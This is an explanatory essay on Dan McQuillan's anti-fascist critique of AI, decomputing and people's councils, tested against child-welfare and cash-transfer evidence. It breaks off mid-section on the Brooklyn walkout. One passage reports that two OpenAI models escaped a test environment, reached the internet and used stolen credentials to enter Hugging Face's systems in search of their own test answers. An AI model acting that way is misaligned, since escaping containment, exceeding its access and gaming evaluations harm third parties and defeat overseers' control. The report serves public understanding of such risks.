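# Dan McQuillan's case for mutual aid and solidarity as the answer to AI

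## What does McQuillan oppose, and why does he reject the usual remedies?

Dan McQuillan is a lecturer in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London. He wants people to refuse much of artificial intelligence and to organise among themselves to meet the needs that governments and companies propose to meet with AI. Many other critics of the technology want fairer systems or firmer regulation instead. McQuillan's case rests on mutual aid and solidarity, ideas with a long history in anarchist and labour politics.

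McQuillan's background is unusual for a social theorist. According to openDemocracy's author page *Dan McQuillan*, he has a PhD in experimental particle physics and was Amnesty International's director of e-communications. In *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, a 2022 newsletter review of his book, Andrus and tang add that he founded a citizen science project for young people in Kosovo and took part in the 2001 protests against the G8 summit in Genoa.

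McQuillan's position has hardened. In 2018 he proposed people's councils, assemblies where people could contest algorithmic decisions that affected them, and he still held that machine learning was not inherently bad. In the essay *Non-Fascist AI* (2019), he looked forward to a different kind of AI with such councils at its centre. The chapter "Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid" followed in 2021, and the book *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. About a year later, in Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, he said he would "basically write off AI as we currently know it". Since then he has focused on decomputing, his name for refusing large-scale computing and building alternatives to it. The publications list at Goldsmiths includes a 2025 seminar, "Responsible AI Means Decomputing", and a chapter for 2026, "AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing".

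### A technology for sorting people

McQuillan uses "AI" to mean machine learning, together with the institutions that use it and the assumptions they bring to it. His criticism starts from how machine learning works. Engineers take many past cases, reduce each to a set of numerical features, and label each with its known outcome. The computer then adjusts a model over many rounds of calculation until the model's predictions are as close as possible to the labels. In a sorting task, the result is a decision boundary that separates, say, new cases that count as likely fraud from those that do not.

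Such a boundary records what tends to occur together in the data, but not why. That may do little harm in a photo album, but in a welfare office, as McQuillan argued in 2019, officials treat the correlation as a finding about the person and, because it is a prediction, act on it before anything has happened. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), an extract adapted from the book, describes one of his clearest examples, NarxCare. This American database scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Vets prescribe opioids to dogs under the owner's name, so owners of sick pets could end up with alarming scores. Hospitals and doctors then denied painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. The system also treated past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction, so patients could lose medication because they had been abused.

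McQuillan thinks public bodies want such tools because of austerity. After the 2008 financial crash, governments cut services while demand for them rose, and software that ranks claimants offered a way to ration what remained without a public argument about the cuts. He described AI to Computer Weekly as "statistically refined ways to divide an ever smaller pie". The ranking also shifts blame, since a family marked as high risk seems to be the source of its own trouble. The model leaves out the poverty that the family shares with its whole street, because that poverty does not help to tell one household from another.

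This is persuasive as an account of scoring systems, where McQuillan has real cases to support it, but it has aged badly as an account of AI in general. In ResearchPod's *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*, a 2022 podcast, he said that the technology does not produce anything and is good only at allocating and withholding. Four years later Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported that its models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. McQuillan needs other arguments against systems that write text and code, and since 2025 he has relied on arguments about how much energy they consume and how employers use them to weaken job protections.

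Reviewers of the book disagreed about its diagnosis. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023), in a review also titled *Resisting AI*, thought the book lacked the detailed technical analysis its social claims required. Andrus and tang, one of whom had spent two and a half years at an industry-backed body for responsible AI, valued it for giving a single explanation of bias, opacity and exploitation. They had grown tired of treating these as separate faults to fix one at a time.

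### What he means by fascism

That explanation relies on what he calls resonance, a fit between how a technology works and how a politics works. Machine learning draws boundaries between groups using features it finds in the data, much as far-right politics uses supposedly innate traits to divide those who belong from those who do not. "I'm not saying AI is fascist", he told Computer Weekly, arguing instead that it lends itself to fascist solutions. He does not always keep to this distinction, and *Non-Fascist AI* has a section on how to resist "fascist AI".

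McQuillan defines fascism most fully in the ResearchPod interview, where he said that fascist parties have seldom taken power in their own right. He called fascism mostly a "foot soldier of the status quo", which people in power use when ordinary democratic methods no longer keep control, and said they have always used it against workers. In print he also uses the word for a habit of mind and a legal condition. He takes the first from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann was unable to question instructions or think about their consequences. McQuillan holds that a clerk who follows a score can fall into the same thoughtlessness under any government. The legal condition is the state of exception, in which an authority suspends people's rights. His example is the American no-fly list, which keeps people off aeroplanes without giving them a reason or a way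 to object.

These are different things, and historians usually centre their definitions of fascism on extreme nationalism and the promise of national rebirth instead. McQuillan mentions national rebirth, but his definition does not depend on it. Because his use of the word covers both Eichmann and a careless benefits clerk, it is a poor guide to how much danger a country is in.

McQuillan's examples support his argument better than his definitions do. The American retailer Target once used purchases such as lotion and cotton buds to work out, for marketing, which of its customers were pregnant. McQuillan pointed out that after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the same inference could help the police build a case. A later government can inherit a tool and use it for repression even if nobody designed it for that, and readers can accept this point without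 settling what fascism is.

McQuillan therefore sees anti-fascism as preventive. He wants social arrangements that make people hard to divide to be in place early, because open opposition to a fascist government comes "far too late".

### Four terms for the alternative

*Mutual aid* means that people meet one another's needs directly, without a charity, market or state in between. For example, neighbours might do each other's shopping when someone is ill. Nobody has to fill in a form or show that they deserve help, and this week's helper may need help next week. McQuillan values the lack of assessment as much as the help itself, because assessment is the part of welfare that AI takes over.

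*Solidarity* means treating other people's struggles as part of one's own. Lorry drivers act out of solidarity when they refuse to cross a picket line of warehouse packers, even though their own pay is not in dispute. McQuillan told ResearchPod that solidarity is the tactical name for mutual care and interdependence, so he means a starting point for organising rather than a feeling of sympathy.

In *commoning*, people share and manage a resource they depend on, as allotment holders do when they agree who waters when and who mends the fence. McQuillan extends the idea to risks. For example, workmates who pay into a sick fund and run it themselves share the risk of illness, whereas an insurer would price each person's risk separately. The opposite of commoning is enclosure, which historically meant fencing off common land for private owners, and he sees AI as its latest stage.

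A *people's council* is an assembly of the people a system affects, and it decides whether and how anyone may use that system. Suppose a landlord wants software to predict which tenants will fall behind with the rent. The tenants would meet as equals and look for a decision they could all commit to. They could reject the software. They could also reject the question of who will fall behind and ask why so many of them struggle with the rent, which is the step McQuillan cares about most. Councils with the same concern would federate through deputies they could recall. Andrus and tang note that McQuillan separates his workers' councils from trade unions and citizens' juries, though in the Computer Weekly interview he also recommended citizens' juries as a check on AI in housing and welfare.

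### Why the official remedies do not satisfy him

McQuillan objects that most proposals for dealing with harmful AI would keep sorting people and try to do it better. He makes this point most briefly in a talk, *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (2019). Cleaner data would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged, but the system would still rank everyone against a single idea of what is best. Having a human check the machine's decisions adds little protection, because that person works for the institution that bought the machine.

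McQuillan regards ethics codes as public relations, meant to calm the public while the industry carries on. He takes fairness law more seriously but thinks it is inadequate because it assumes that society was fair before algorithms arrived. A court can stop a lender from treating two equally poor applicants differently because of their race, but it does not address why both are poor. McQuillan expects algorithms to amplify injustices like this, which the law allows, the most.

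McQuillan will not look to the state for protection, because he sees a continuity between liberal and fascist states and believes that more openly authoritarian governments are on the way. But one of his own examples complicates this position. In 2025 he cited Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of welfare fraud, and credited its end to a grassroots campaign "and an eventual public inquiry". A public inquiry is an official remedy, and the campaigners seem to have got further in this case because they could put pressure on a state institution.

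McQuillan's longest attack on current policy is *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025), which he wrote for Computer Weekly when the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government promised a large expansion of computing power, "AI Growth Zones" that would give data centre developers land and electricity, and national strength through "Sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity under a country's own control. McQuillan finds the phrase nationalistic and doubts that the country would have that control. He argues that only the largest companies can afford the data and computing that big models require, so a school or hospital service that comes to depend on these models hands power to Silicon Valley, which he calls "privatisation by the backdoor". If the government built its own model, that would address his objection about ownership but not the one about electricity. He notes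 that the city authority had to stop new housing in West London for a time because data centres were using up the available grid supply.

In the same article he criticizes AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful systems under human control, and the AI Safety Institute that Britain had set up to test such systems. He thinks the institute exists to prevent an "imagined" danger, that AI might help make bioweapons or take over by itself, while everyday harms continue. He traces the worry to a belief in artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person at everything, and that belief to Victorian eugenics, whose founders ranked people by intelligence. This history is a weak argument. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson did help develop the statistics of correlation for eugenic ends, but researchers use the same statistics to show how poverty affects health, and whether a machine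 can escape its operators' control does not depend on who first measured intelligence. His complaint about priorities is stronger, because testing whether AI could help make bioweapons does nothing for someone whom an algorithm has wrongly charged with fraud.

McQuillan's objections would also apply to a slowdown led by governments. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, in case AI systems begin to design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. McQuillan wrote his objections before this statement, but they extend to it because the signatories include the people building the systems,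 they appeal to a state he does not trust, and the danger they describe is the one he calls imagined. His own proposal, decomputing, begins with refusing new data centres for AI, which is more drastic than anything in the statement. He and the signatories disagree about who should control a slowdown. Experts who spoke to Nolan said that no company can credibly slow down alone and that someone neutral has to verify that all of them do. It is hard to imagine a local assembly doing that for a laboratory on another continent.

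The safety side can also point to what OpenAI disclosed that same month. Two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet through an unknown security flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of the answers to their own test. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its internal testing. McQuillan had written in January 2025 that claims about AI agents able to plan and act for themselves already seemed "dated and discredited". The incident shows that he was wrong about that, though it was not a takeover and does not prove that one will come.

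## Why does he set relationships against optimisation?

*Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (McQuillan, 2021) sets out the philosophical argument behind these objections. McQuillan argues that machine learning can work only on separate things with measurable attributes, whereas people's relations with one another and with the material world make them who they are. He concludes that anyone who wants to undo the harm should start from solidarity and mutual aid rather than from a better algorithm.

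### What a loss function does

A machine learning system improves by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the known answers. The formula that produces this number is called the loss function.

A child-protection office might have records on three families. The first had one past report of suspected maltreatment and the second had two, and both kept their children. The third had four, and the authorities took the child into care. A very simple model multiplies the number of reports by a weight and treats the result as the risk. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the model's predictions and the true answers, which are 1 for removal and 0 for no removal.

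| Weight | Predicted risk for the three families | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.41 |
| 0.19 | 0.19, 0.38, 0.76 | 0.04 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.30, 0.60, 1.20 | 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.49 |

A weight of about 0.19 works best, so the computer uses it, and a new family with three reports gets a predicted risk of 0.57. A neural network does the same kind of thing with millions or billions of weights.

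Most of McQuillan's premises are visible here. Someone had to choose a target before the calculation could start, and chose removal because the office records it. Removal is a stand-in for abuse, and he thinks such stand-ins are inevitable because a database can't directly record a goal like keeping children safe. The calculation treats each family separately, as a row of attributes. It also makes unlike things comparable. If the office adds missed medical appointments with a weight of 0.05, one past report counts as much as roughly four missed appointments. McQuillan compares this to money, which also lets people trade unlike things against each other.

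The weight also doesn't explain why the reports were made. The third family may have had four reports because the child was in danger or because a neighbour bore a grudge, and the loss is the same either way. The prediction doesn't show whether a visit from a social worker would help.

This is a fair description of real tools. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied one that a county in Colorado uses to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It predicts whether the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years. It relies mainly on the household's past dealings with the agency and does not use the allegation that prompted the call. Workers see a score from 1 to 20, with no reasons given.

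### From the sum to society

McQuillan goes further and says that treating the world as entities with attributes already commits us philosophically to separate individuals. That does not follow. People who compile a census list households one by one without having to believe that families are unconnected. The Colorado tool even counts the records of other people in the household. He could reply that a relation becomes one more property of the child once it is entered in the child's row of data, and this weaker claim seems right. Even when a model covers a whole county and so picks up poverty, it counts poverty against each poor household separately, which turns a condition they share into a set of individual risks.

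McQuillan also concedes that it "doesn't seem problematic" to classify and rank the likely failures of an engineering infrastructure, and says the trouble grows as the method comes closer to people. But the calculation is the same whether it ranks water pipes or parents. If ranking pipes is harmless, the harm cannot come from minimising a loss, and must come from what an institution with power over people does with the ranking. In the same chapter he calls AI "a racist technology" because it operates by segregating. A ranking of water pipes also separates things, so this claim goes further than his concession allows.

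Stürmer and Carrigan noticed a gap of this kind in the 2022 book. The complaint that it lacks a detailed technical analysis comes from the summary at the head of their review. In the review itself, they call his explanations of machine learning "brilliantly clear" but object to a disconnect between the technical and social parts. They think the social part rarely goes beyond what twentieth-century critics had already written about bureaucracy. One could answer that more detail about neural networks would not help, because the harm arises in the welfare office, where a paper checklist could do similar damage. I think that is a good answer, but it has a drawback.

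 McQuillan then needs evidence about particular institutions, and such evidence can go against him.

### Why he does not want a return to human values

People whom algorithms have treated as data will probably demand to be treated as human beings. McQuillan compares them to the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, who demanded that colonised people count as fully human. He finds this reaction natural but warns against it, calling it "reactive humanism".

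McQuillan worries that the usual idea of the human brings old problems with it. It separates humanity from the rest of nature, which then looks like raw material, and at various times it has excluded some people from humanity. It prizes rational intelligence, which eugenicists used to rank human worth. It also pictures each person as a self-contained chooser who deserves reward or blame, a view already built into risk scores for parents. Appealing to human values might therefore make such judgements milder without challenging the practice of judging people.

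This history is one-sided. Abolitionists, like Fanon, appealed to a common humanity to widen who counted as human, and individual rights are often the most direct protection against an algorithm. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an earlier tool of the same kind as Colorado's, and an Associated Press investigation found that families there and their lawyers were not allowed to know the families' scores. A right to see one's own score would help them, and it is the sort of right that belongs to a separate individual. Only human beings can attend McQuillan's people's councils, although he insists that the councils are not "collectivised humanism".

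### What he takes from Barad and others

As an alternative, he draws on Karen Barad, a physicist turned philosopher who builds on Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics. Light behaves like a wave in one experimental arrangement and like a stream of particles in another. Bohr concluded that such properties belong to the whole arrangement, not to the light alone. Barad extends this idea to the rest of the world in a theory called agential realism, in which things acquire their boundaries and properties within the practices that handle and measure them. Barad calls this process intra-action, because "interaction" suggests two things that already exist separately before they meet.

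Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, Barad argues that an apparatus can be an institution as well as a laboratory instrument. For example, there may be real trouble at home before anyone calls the hotline, but it takes a database, a formula and an official to produce a "high-risk family" with a score of 20. If an investigator then visits, the record of that visit can raise the family's next score. McQuillan finds hope in this, because people can remake boundaries that their own practices have made.

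He overstates Bohr's conclusion by calling it irrefutable at the quantum level. The experimental results are well established, but physicists still disagree about how to interpret them, and in David Bohm's interpretation particles have definite positions whether or not anyone measures them. The social claim does not depend on the physics, because anyone can observe that official categories change the lives of the people in them.

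Agential realism gives no guidance on which boundaries to redraw, so McQuillan turns to María Puig de la Bellacasa's book *Matters of Care*. He cites it for the idea that care begins with whoever a boundary excludes and with the unequal consequences for the most vulnerable. He also takes "cosmopolitics" from the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, meaning attention to the many kinds of beings on which people depend. He connects it with slowing down any process that treats everything alike, a task he gives to the councils.

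The danger of attributing agency to machines, rivers and databases is that nobody in particular seems responsible. McQuillan faults actor-network theory, a school of sociology that traces networks of people and things, because it describes how things come about but does not aim at what should be. He therefore ends with Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, who holds that human lives depend on vast webs of living and non-living things and that what people do still matters.

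### Acting "as if"

McQuillan moves from this philosophy to politics in only a few lines, asking people to act "as if solidarity were not only a stance but a core facet of being". Mutual aid would then be part of what makes a society, rather than something that already formed individuals may choose to add.

The claim that relations form people does not logically imply that we should choose solidarity, because domination is a relation too. An abusive parent and a child shape each other profoundly, but nobody concludes that they should stay together. Preferring solidarity to domination requires a value, which in McQuillan's argument is care. People can also reach his politics without his metaphysics, since someone who firmly believes in separate individuals can still join a tenants' union or vote to end child poverty.

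The words "as if" suggest that he knows this. He calls the starting point speculative and the approach pragmatic, so it is better to read him as proposing an experiment in which people live as though solidarity were basic and see what sort of society results. That is easier to defend. It also means that the proposal should be judged by its results, and he offers a case where we can check them.

### Predicting abuse or reducing poverty

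Following the social work researcher Emily Keddell, McQuillan asks why anyone should pay for deep learning systems that predict which parents are likely to abuse their children. Poverty and drug abuse correlate strongly with child abuse, so governments could instead spend the money on reducing poverty and making drug treatment accessible.

The proposal rests on a correlation between poverty and neglect, the kind of evidence he refuses to accept from a machine. Mental illness can make a parent both poor and neglectful, and officials may watch poor families more closely. Whether money or risk scores protect children is a causal question, and researchers have now run experiments on both.

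In the Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to go through the new reports and send an investigator in roughly three out of ten cases. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills let the teams see the risk score for a random selection of households and withheld it for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children. They measured harm using hospital records, which do not depend on whom the agency chooses to investigate.

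The trial is decent evidence that showing teams the score had a modest benefit. Where teams could see it, a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance a little under one time in twenty. Injury admissions were 21 percent lower, or about three fewer per hundred children, but this difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills had reported a 29 percent reduction in a January 2025 draft. They chose the six types of hospital visit in advance but not the formula that combines them, although other formulas gave similar results. The trial also belongs to a research programme that the tool's developer co-leads.

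The way the workers used the score is more awkward for McQuillan than the size of the effect. He had predicted that people inside such systems would become careless because they could not challenge the numbers. These workers investigated no more families than before, and no more high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of a family's history and left them freer to discuss what had changed at home. Low-scoring Black children had been far more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores, and that gap closed when the teams saw the score. Only 170 Black children took part, so the finding is fragile, but it is some evidence against automated segregation.

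The trial supports one of McQuillan's premises. Grimon and Mills estimate that a computer acting on the score alone would have done worse than the workers who could see it. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, but the workers could also consider whether a visit would help.

A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had a harsher result. It tested a score on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, also in the United States. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial gaps did not widen. Some of that fall may come from the placements, since a child in foster care is no longer at home to be reported. Evidence from two counties is not enough to settle the matter, and Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic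 Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, described earlier findings on such tools as divergent and hard to apply elsewhere.

### What money does

The evidence on income comes from more places. *Income Support Helps Families Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare Involvement* (2026) reviews 19 studies. It was published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), an American institute that argues for such support. One of the studies, Cancian, Slack and Yang (2010), used a randomised experiment to compare mothers on welfare who received all the child support that the other parent paid with mothers who received only part of it. According to CBPP, mothers who received the full amount were about 10 percent less likely to have a report that the child welfare agency took up over two years.

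Other researchers use chance differences in timing. In California, a low-income family gets a larger tax refund in the first year if their baby is born in late December rather than early January. Rittenhouse (2023), in *Income and Child Maltreatment*, used this difference to estimate that an extra $1,000 cuts reports over the next three years by 3 percent and days in foster care by 8 percent. In Alaska, where the state pays every resident a share of its oil revenue, a similar comparison gave an estimated 10 percent fall in reports.

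The largest effect comes from Flint, Michigan. Since January 2024, a scheme called Rx Kids has offered every expectant mother in the city $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month for the baby's first year. Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Investigations of Infant Maltreatment*, found that the share of infants subject to a maltreatment investigation in their first six months fell from 21.7 to 15.5 percent, while it rose slightly in 21 similar cities. They estimate that the scheme lowered the share by 7 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 13. However, Flint was not chosen at random, and the fall in cases that investigators confirmed was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the drop in investigations may therefore reflect fewer reports about poor households rather than less harm to infants.

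Other results are less encouraging. In *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing*, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,000 poor mothers to receive either $333 or $20 a month. Mothers on the larger sum did more enriching activities with their children but did not report significantly less hardship. In Milwaukee, the Wisconsin Child Abuse and Neglect Prevention Board sponsored a trial that offered families one-off emergency cash and help claiming benefits after an investigation had closed. Early figures looked promising for some groups, but a fuller analysis of 5,840 families found no statistically significant difference. The William T. Grant Foundation describes a trial it is helping to fund in Illinois, which is now giving monthly cash to families already in the child welfare system and will test McQuillan's proposal more directly.

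His example also doesn't match the evidence, because he writes about abuse, while CBPP finds that income has its strongest effect on neglect and a weaker one on physical abuse. Since 63 percent of confirmed American cases in 2024 involved neglect alone, his remedy could still help many children, though perhaps not those in the most violent homes.

His premise about drugs is sound. *Prevalence and Treatment of Maternal Substance Use Disorder in Child Welfare* cites estimates that parental substance use is a factor in 27 to 42 percent of child welfare cases. It is harder to establish whether treatment prevents maltreatment. Saldana, Chapman and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with 99 parents, reported in *Meeting the Needs of Families Involved in the Child Welfare System*, but the programme combined drug treatment with mental health care, parenting lessons and practical support, so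 the trial cannot isolate the effect of the drug treatment.

### Does he have to choose?

None of these studies compares a dollar spent on a risk score with a dollar spent on families, and a county could do both. The Colorado tool uses a fast form of regression rather than deep learning, so scrapping it would probably free little money. Rx Kids costs up to $7,500 per baby, or about $8 million for a year's births in Flint. The two measures also meet different needs. Even with the cash, the agency investigated 165 of the 1,065 infants born in Flint in 2024, and someone had to decide which reports to pursue. A score may help with that decision, but it does not reduce the number of families in trouble.

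McQuillan's better reply is political. A tool that makes scarcity easier to manage may weaken the pressure to end it, and county officials who can point to their algorithm may feel less need to raise benefits. This is plausible, but none of the trials measured it.

Redistribution needs less sorting than his critics might expect. Rx Kids has no means test, and mothers need to prove only that they live in Flint and are pregnant or have a new baby. Nearly all eligible mothers join. But somebody still had to decide how much to pay and find the money, and a clinic with ten free treatment places and thirty applicants must decide who gets priority, whether by formula or by discussion.

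Measurement is also how we know the cash worked. To estimate what would have happened in Flint without it, Agarwal and colleagues used a computer to weight the comparison cities so that their combined record matched Flint's earlier trend as closely as possible. The computer did this by minimising a loss function, which is a form of optimisation. McQuillan's objection is therefore stronger against a single target that officials impose on people who cannot change it than against optimisation in general.

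The Flint scheme is not mutual aid. Public and private funders pay for it, a charity called GiveDirectly runs it, and the mothers don't govern it or owe one another anything. It supports McQuillan's view that shared conditions deserve attention before individual risks, but it doesn't show whether people can change those conditions by organising among themselves.

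## What does he ask people to do?

McQuillan's plan for that kind of organising is decomputing. In the January 2025 article on Labour's AI plan, he defined it as refusing hyperscale computing, replacing technical fixes with structures of care, and building other infrastructure from convivial technologies. Hyperscale computing uses very large data centres, typically with more than 5,000 servers each. A convivial technology lets people do more for themselves and stays under their control.

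McQuillan's *Public policymaking*, an article for the anti-poverty charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, defines decomputing more exactly, as depending less on computing at scale, involving the people a policy affects as much as possible, and recognising that calculation cannot replace judgement. Neither definition rules out computers. In HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024), he speaks of constraining computing that is "out of balance with social and environmental justice", which leaves room for computing that is in balance. The idea has a precedent in Tarnoff's Guardian article *To decarbonize we must decomputerize* (2019), which called for a Luddite revolution on environmental and social grounds.

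Since 2025 he has paired decomputing with deautomatisation. The word appears beside degrowth in the abstract of McQuillan (2025), *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing*. In the abstract of *Beyond AI*, his September 2026 paper, he presents deautomatisation and people's councils as ways of reclaiming agency. He defines the term in neither abstract, but he probably means more than switching off software, because a clerk who follows a score without thinking is also acting automatically. If so, deautomatisation would mean restoring the point at which somebody has to think and can say no.

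### From refusal to an alternative

McQuillan asks people to start wherever someone proposes AI as the answer. He takes such a proposal as a sign that people close to the problem already know what needs doing and should organise to do it. Suppose a local authority is short of home carers and wants software that plans their visits to the minute. Carers and clients would first ask what they could do about the shortage together. They might split the hardest shifts, find neighbours to do the shopping, and jointly press for more staff. Everyone would then share the risk of a bad week, whereas the software might leave most of it with the clients it ranked lowest.

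Next they would refuse the software as a group. A manager can discipline one carer who ignores the schedule, but would struggle to discipline the whole team. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan suggests forming people's councils from existing union branches, parent-teacher associations and activist groups. He recommends the same method against data centres. He thinks asking the authorities to enforce their own rules is fruitless. He values an open local assembly because it opposes both the size of the machinery and the remoteness of the people who decide on it.

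McQuillan's larger reason for starting with data centres is that he sees a kind of "total mobilisation" when a government pledges land, electricity and workers to growth through AI. He borrows the phrase from the German writer Ernst Jünger, who used it for the way the First World War drew a whole society's labour and materials into the war effort.

Joint refusal is hard even for people who agree with him. In *Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (2025), university researchers and IT staff who cite McQuillan's book describe trying to organise against AI at their institution. Many colleagues shared the enthusiasm for AI or avoided politics altogether. The workplace culture treated technical work as a matter of merit, so the university's plans looked like progress and objecting to them looked odd.

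After refusing, McQuillan wants people to judge which tools they do want and build alternatives. His examples are renewable energy co-operatives and social care based on mutual aid. He also admires the workers at the occupied GKN factory in Italy, who switched from making lorry axles to making cargo bikes and solar panels. By 2026 he had extended the demand from data centres to all of society's energy and water, which he wants to bring back under social control.

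McQuillan offers these as alternatives to the conditions that make AI attractive, such as understaffed services, but none of them does what AI does. An energy co-operative, for example, can't translate a letter from the immigration office, and someone who needs that letter translated today gets little help from his proposals.

He also understates what people lose by refusing AI. In *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) called AI "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims", and he made much the same point in September. The claim was already untrue of systems that write code. People who refuse a tool that works lose something, and a campaign has to persuade them that they will gain more.

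### Where the ideas come from

Ivan Illich, a priest and social critic, set out the idea of conviviality in his 1973 book *Tools for Conviviality*. He thought a tool can help people up to a point and then start to hinder them. The first few cars, for example, helped their owners get about, but once planners had built a city around cars, anyone without one was stuck. Illich called this a radical monopoly because cars had displaced walking as well as rival vehicles.

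McQuillan takes from Illich the idea of counterfoil research, in which researchers look for early signs that a tool is becoming destructive and design tools that leave everyone freer. Illich's wording for the second task, to "devise tools and tool-systems that optimize the balance of life", is awkward for a critic of optimisation like McQuillan. But McQuillan's programme needs a reason to worry about technologies that succeed, and Illich provides one.

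The degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter turned this into a checklist, the Matrix of Convivial Technology. It covers a tool's effects on relationships, who has access to it, how far users can adapt it, its effects on living things, and whether it is in proportion to its purpose. People can apply the checklist to the materials and infrastructure behind a tool as well as to its use. McQuillan wants people's councils to apply it rigorously.

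McQuillan takes from degrowth an objection that better engineering cannot remove. If chips become twice as efficient and companies respond by running four times as much computing, electricity use still doubles. Supporters of degrowth therefore want limits on total use. They also combine refusal with proposals for living differently, and McQuillan copies this approach.

McQuillan takes his test for machinery, whether it harms the common good, from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They promised to "put down all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", and they were selective. Many of the frames they smashed in Nottinghamshire were hand-powered and of an old design, and the Luddites objected to employers using them to make shoddy goods with cheap labour. In *Data Luddism*, McQuillan points out that machine-breaking went alongside negotiation and petitions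 to Parliament. That history fits poorly with his later view that appeals to the authorities are fruitless.

Destituent power, a term associated with the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, means withdrawing from an institution and meeting the need it served in another way, until it no longer has power over the people who relied on it. Revolutionaries, by contrast, usually want to take over the state or found a new one. The idea suits McQuillan, who does not want to run the state and argues in *Beyond AI* that people can reclaim essential infrastructure even if the wider system is collapsing. But people can withdraw only if they have another way to meet their needs, and a disabled claimant, for example, cannot give up benefits unless someone else will pay the rent.

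British cybernetics, the last of these sources, was a mid-twentieth-century study of how animals, machines and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. One of its founders, W. Ross Ashby, argued that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance it must handle. If households have thirty kinds of problem and head office has three standard replies, most problems will get the wrong reply. Neighbours and front-line staff can improvise more replies. This argument probably helps McQuillan most, because it gives a reason for local control even to people who don't already favour it. He describes the case he builds from cybernetics and destituent power as a plausibility argument, so he claims only that such a society could work, not that one has.

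### Questions for an AI tutor

To see how Vetter's questions work, suppose a secondary school could either rent a chatbot tutor from a large AI company or run a small model on its own computer.

| Question | Rented chatbot | Small model at the school |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do to relationships? | Pupils talk to a screen, though the teacher may have more time for small groups | The same |
| Who can use it, and who can make it? | Any pupil with a laptop can use it, but only a few companies can make it | Any pupil can use it, and a university or a group of schools could make it |
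| Can people adapt it? | Teachers can change its instructions, but the company can alter or withdraw it | A technician can modify it or keep the old version |
| How does it affect living things? | It needs electricity and cooling water at a distant data centre | It needs some electricity at the school |
| Is it in proportion to the task? | A model that can also write software explains fractions | It is closer to the task but probably makes more mistakes |

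The small model does better on most rows but no better on the first, which McQuillan cares about most. There the answer depends on how and when a school uses the software. A school could use the same tutor to cut teaching posts or to help with homework at ten at night.

The answers do not add up to a score, so teachers, parents and pupils would have to argue about which matter most, which McQuillan would welcome. The weakness is that only the last question comes close to covering whether pupils learn anything, and discussion cannot settle that. To find out, the school would have to try the tutor with some classes and not others and compare the results. A council should also hear from pupils who have nobody at home to help them, because they may lose most if it rejects the tutor.

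### The walkout in Brooklyn

McQuillan cites a real case of pupils refusing educational software, but he gets some of it wrong. He wrote in the 2025 article that Facebook's non-profit arm put an online platform into a California public school system in 2018, and that it took mass resistance by 17-year-olds to get rid of it.

The protest took place in New York, where *'Dear Mr. Zuckerberg'* (Sullivan, 2018) reported that nearly 100 students walked out of the Secondary School for Journalism in Brooklyn on 5 November. The platform they were protesting, Summit Learning, came from a network of charter schools in California and Washington, which may explain the mistake about the location. Facebook lent engineers to help build it, and it later received support from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Mark Zuckerberg founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan.

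Students complained of spending hours a day in front of a screen and having to teach themselves. Kelly Hernandez, an organiser, said they had talked to the principal and their parents had phoned the school, but nothing had changed. Then report cards arrived without credits that some students needed to graduate. Genota (2018), in *Brooklyn Students Protest Use of Online Learning Platform Designed by Summit Learning*, described system crashes and a student who could not log in for two months.

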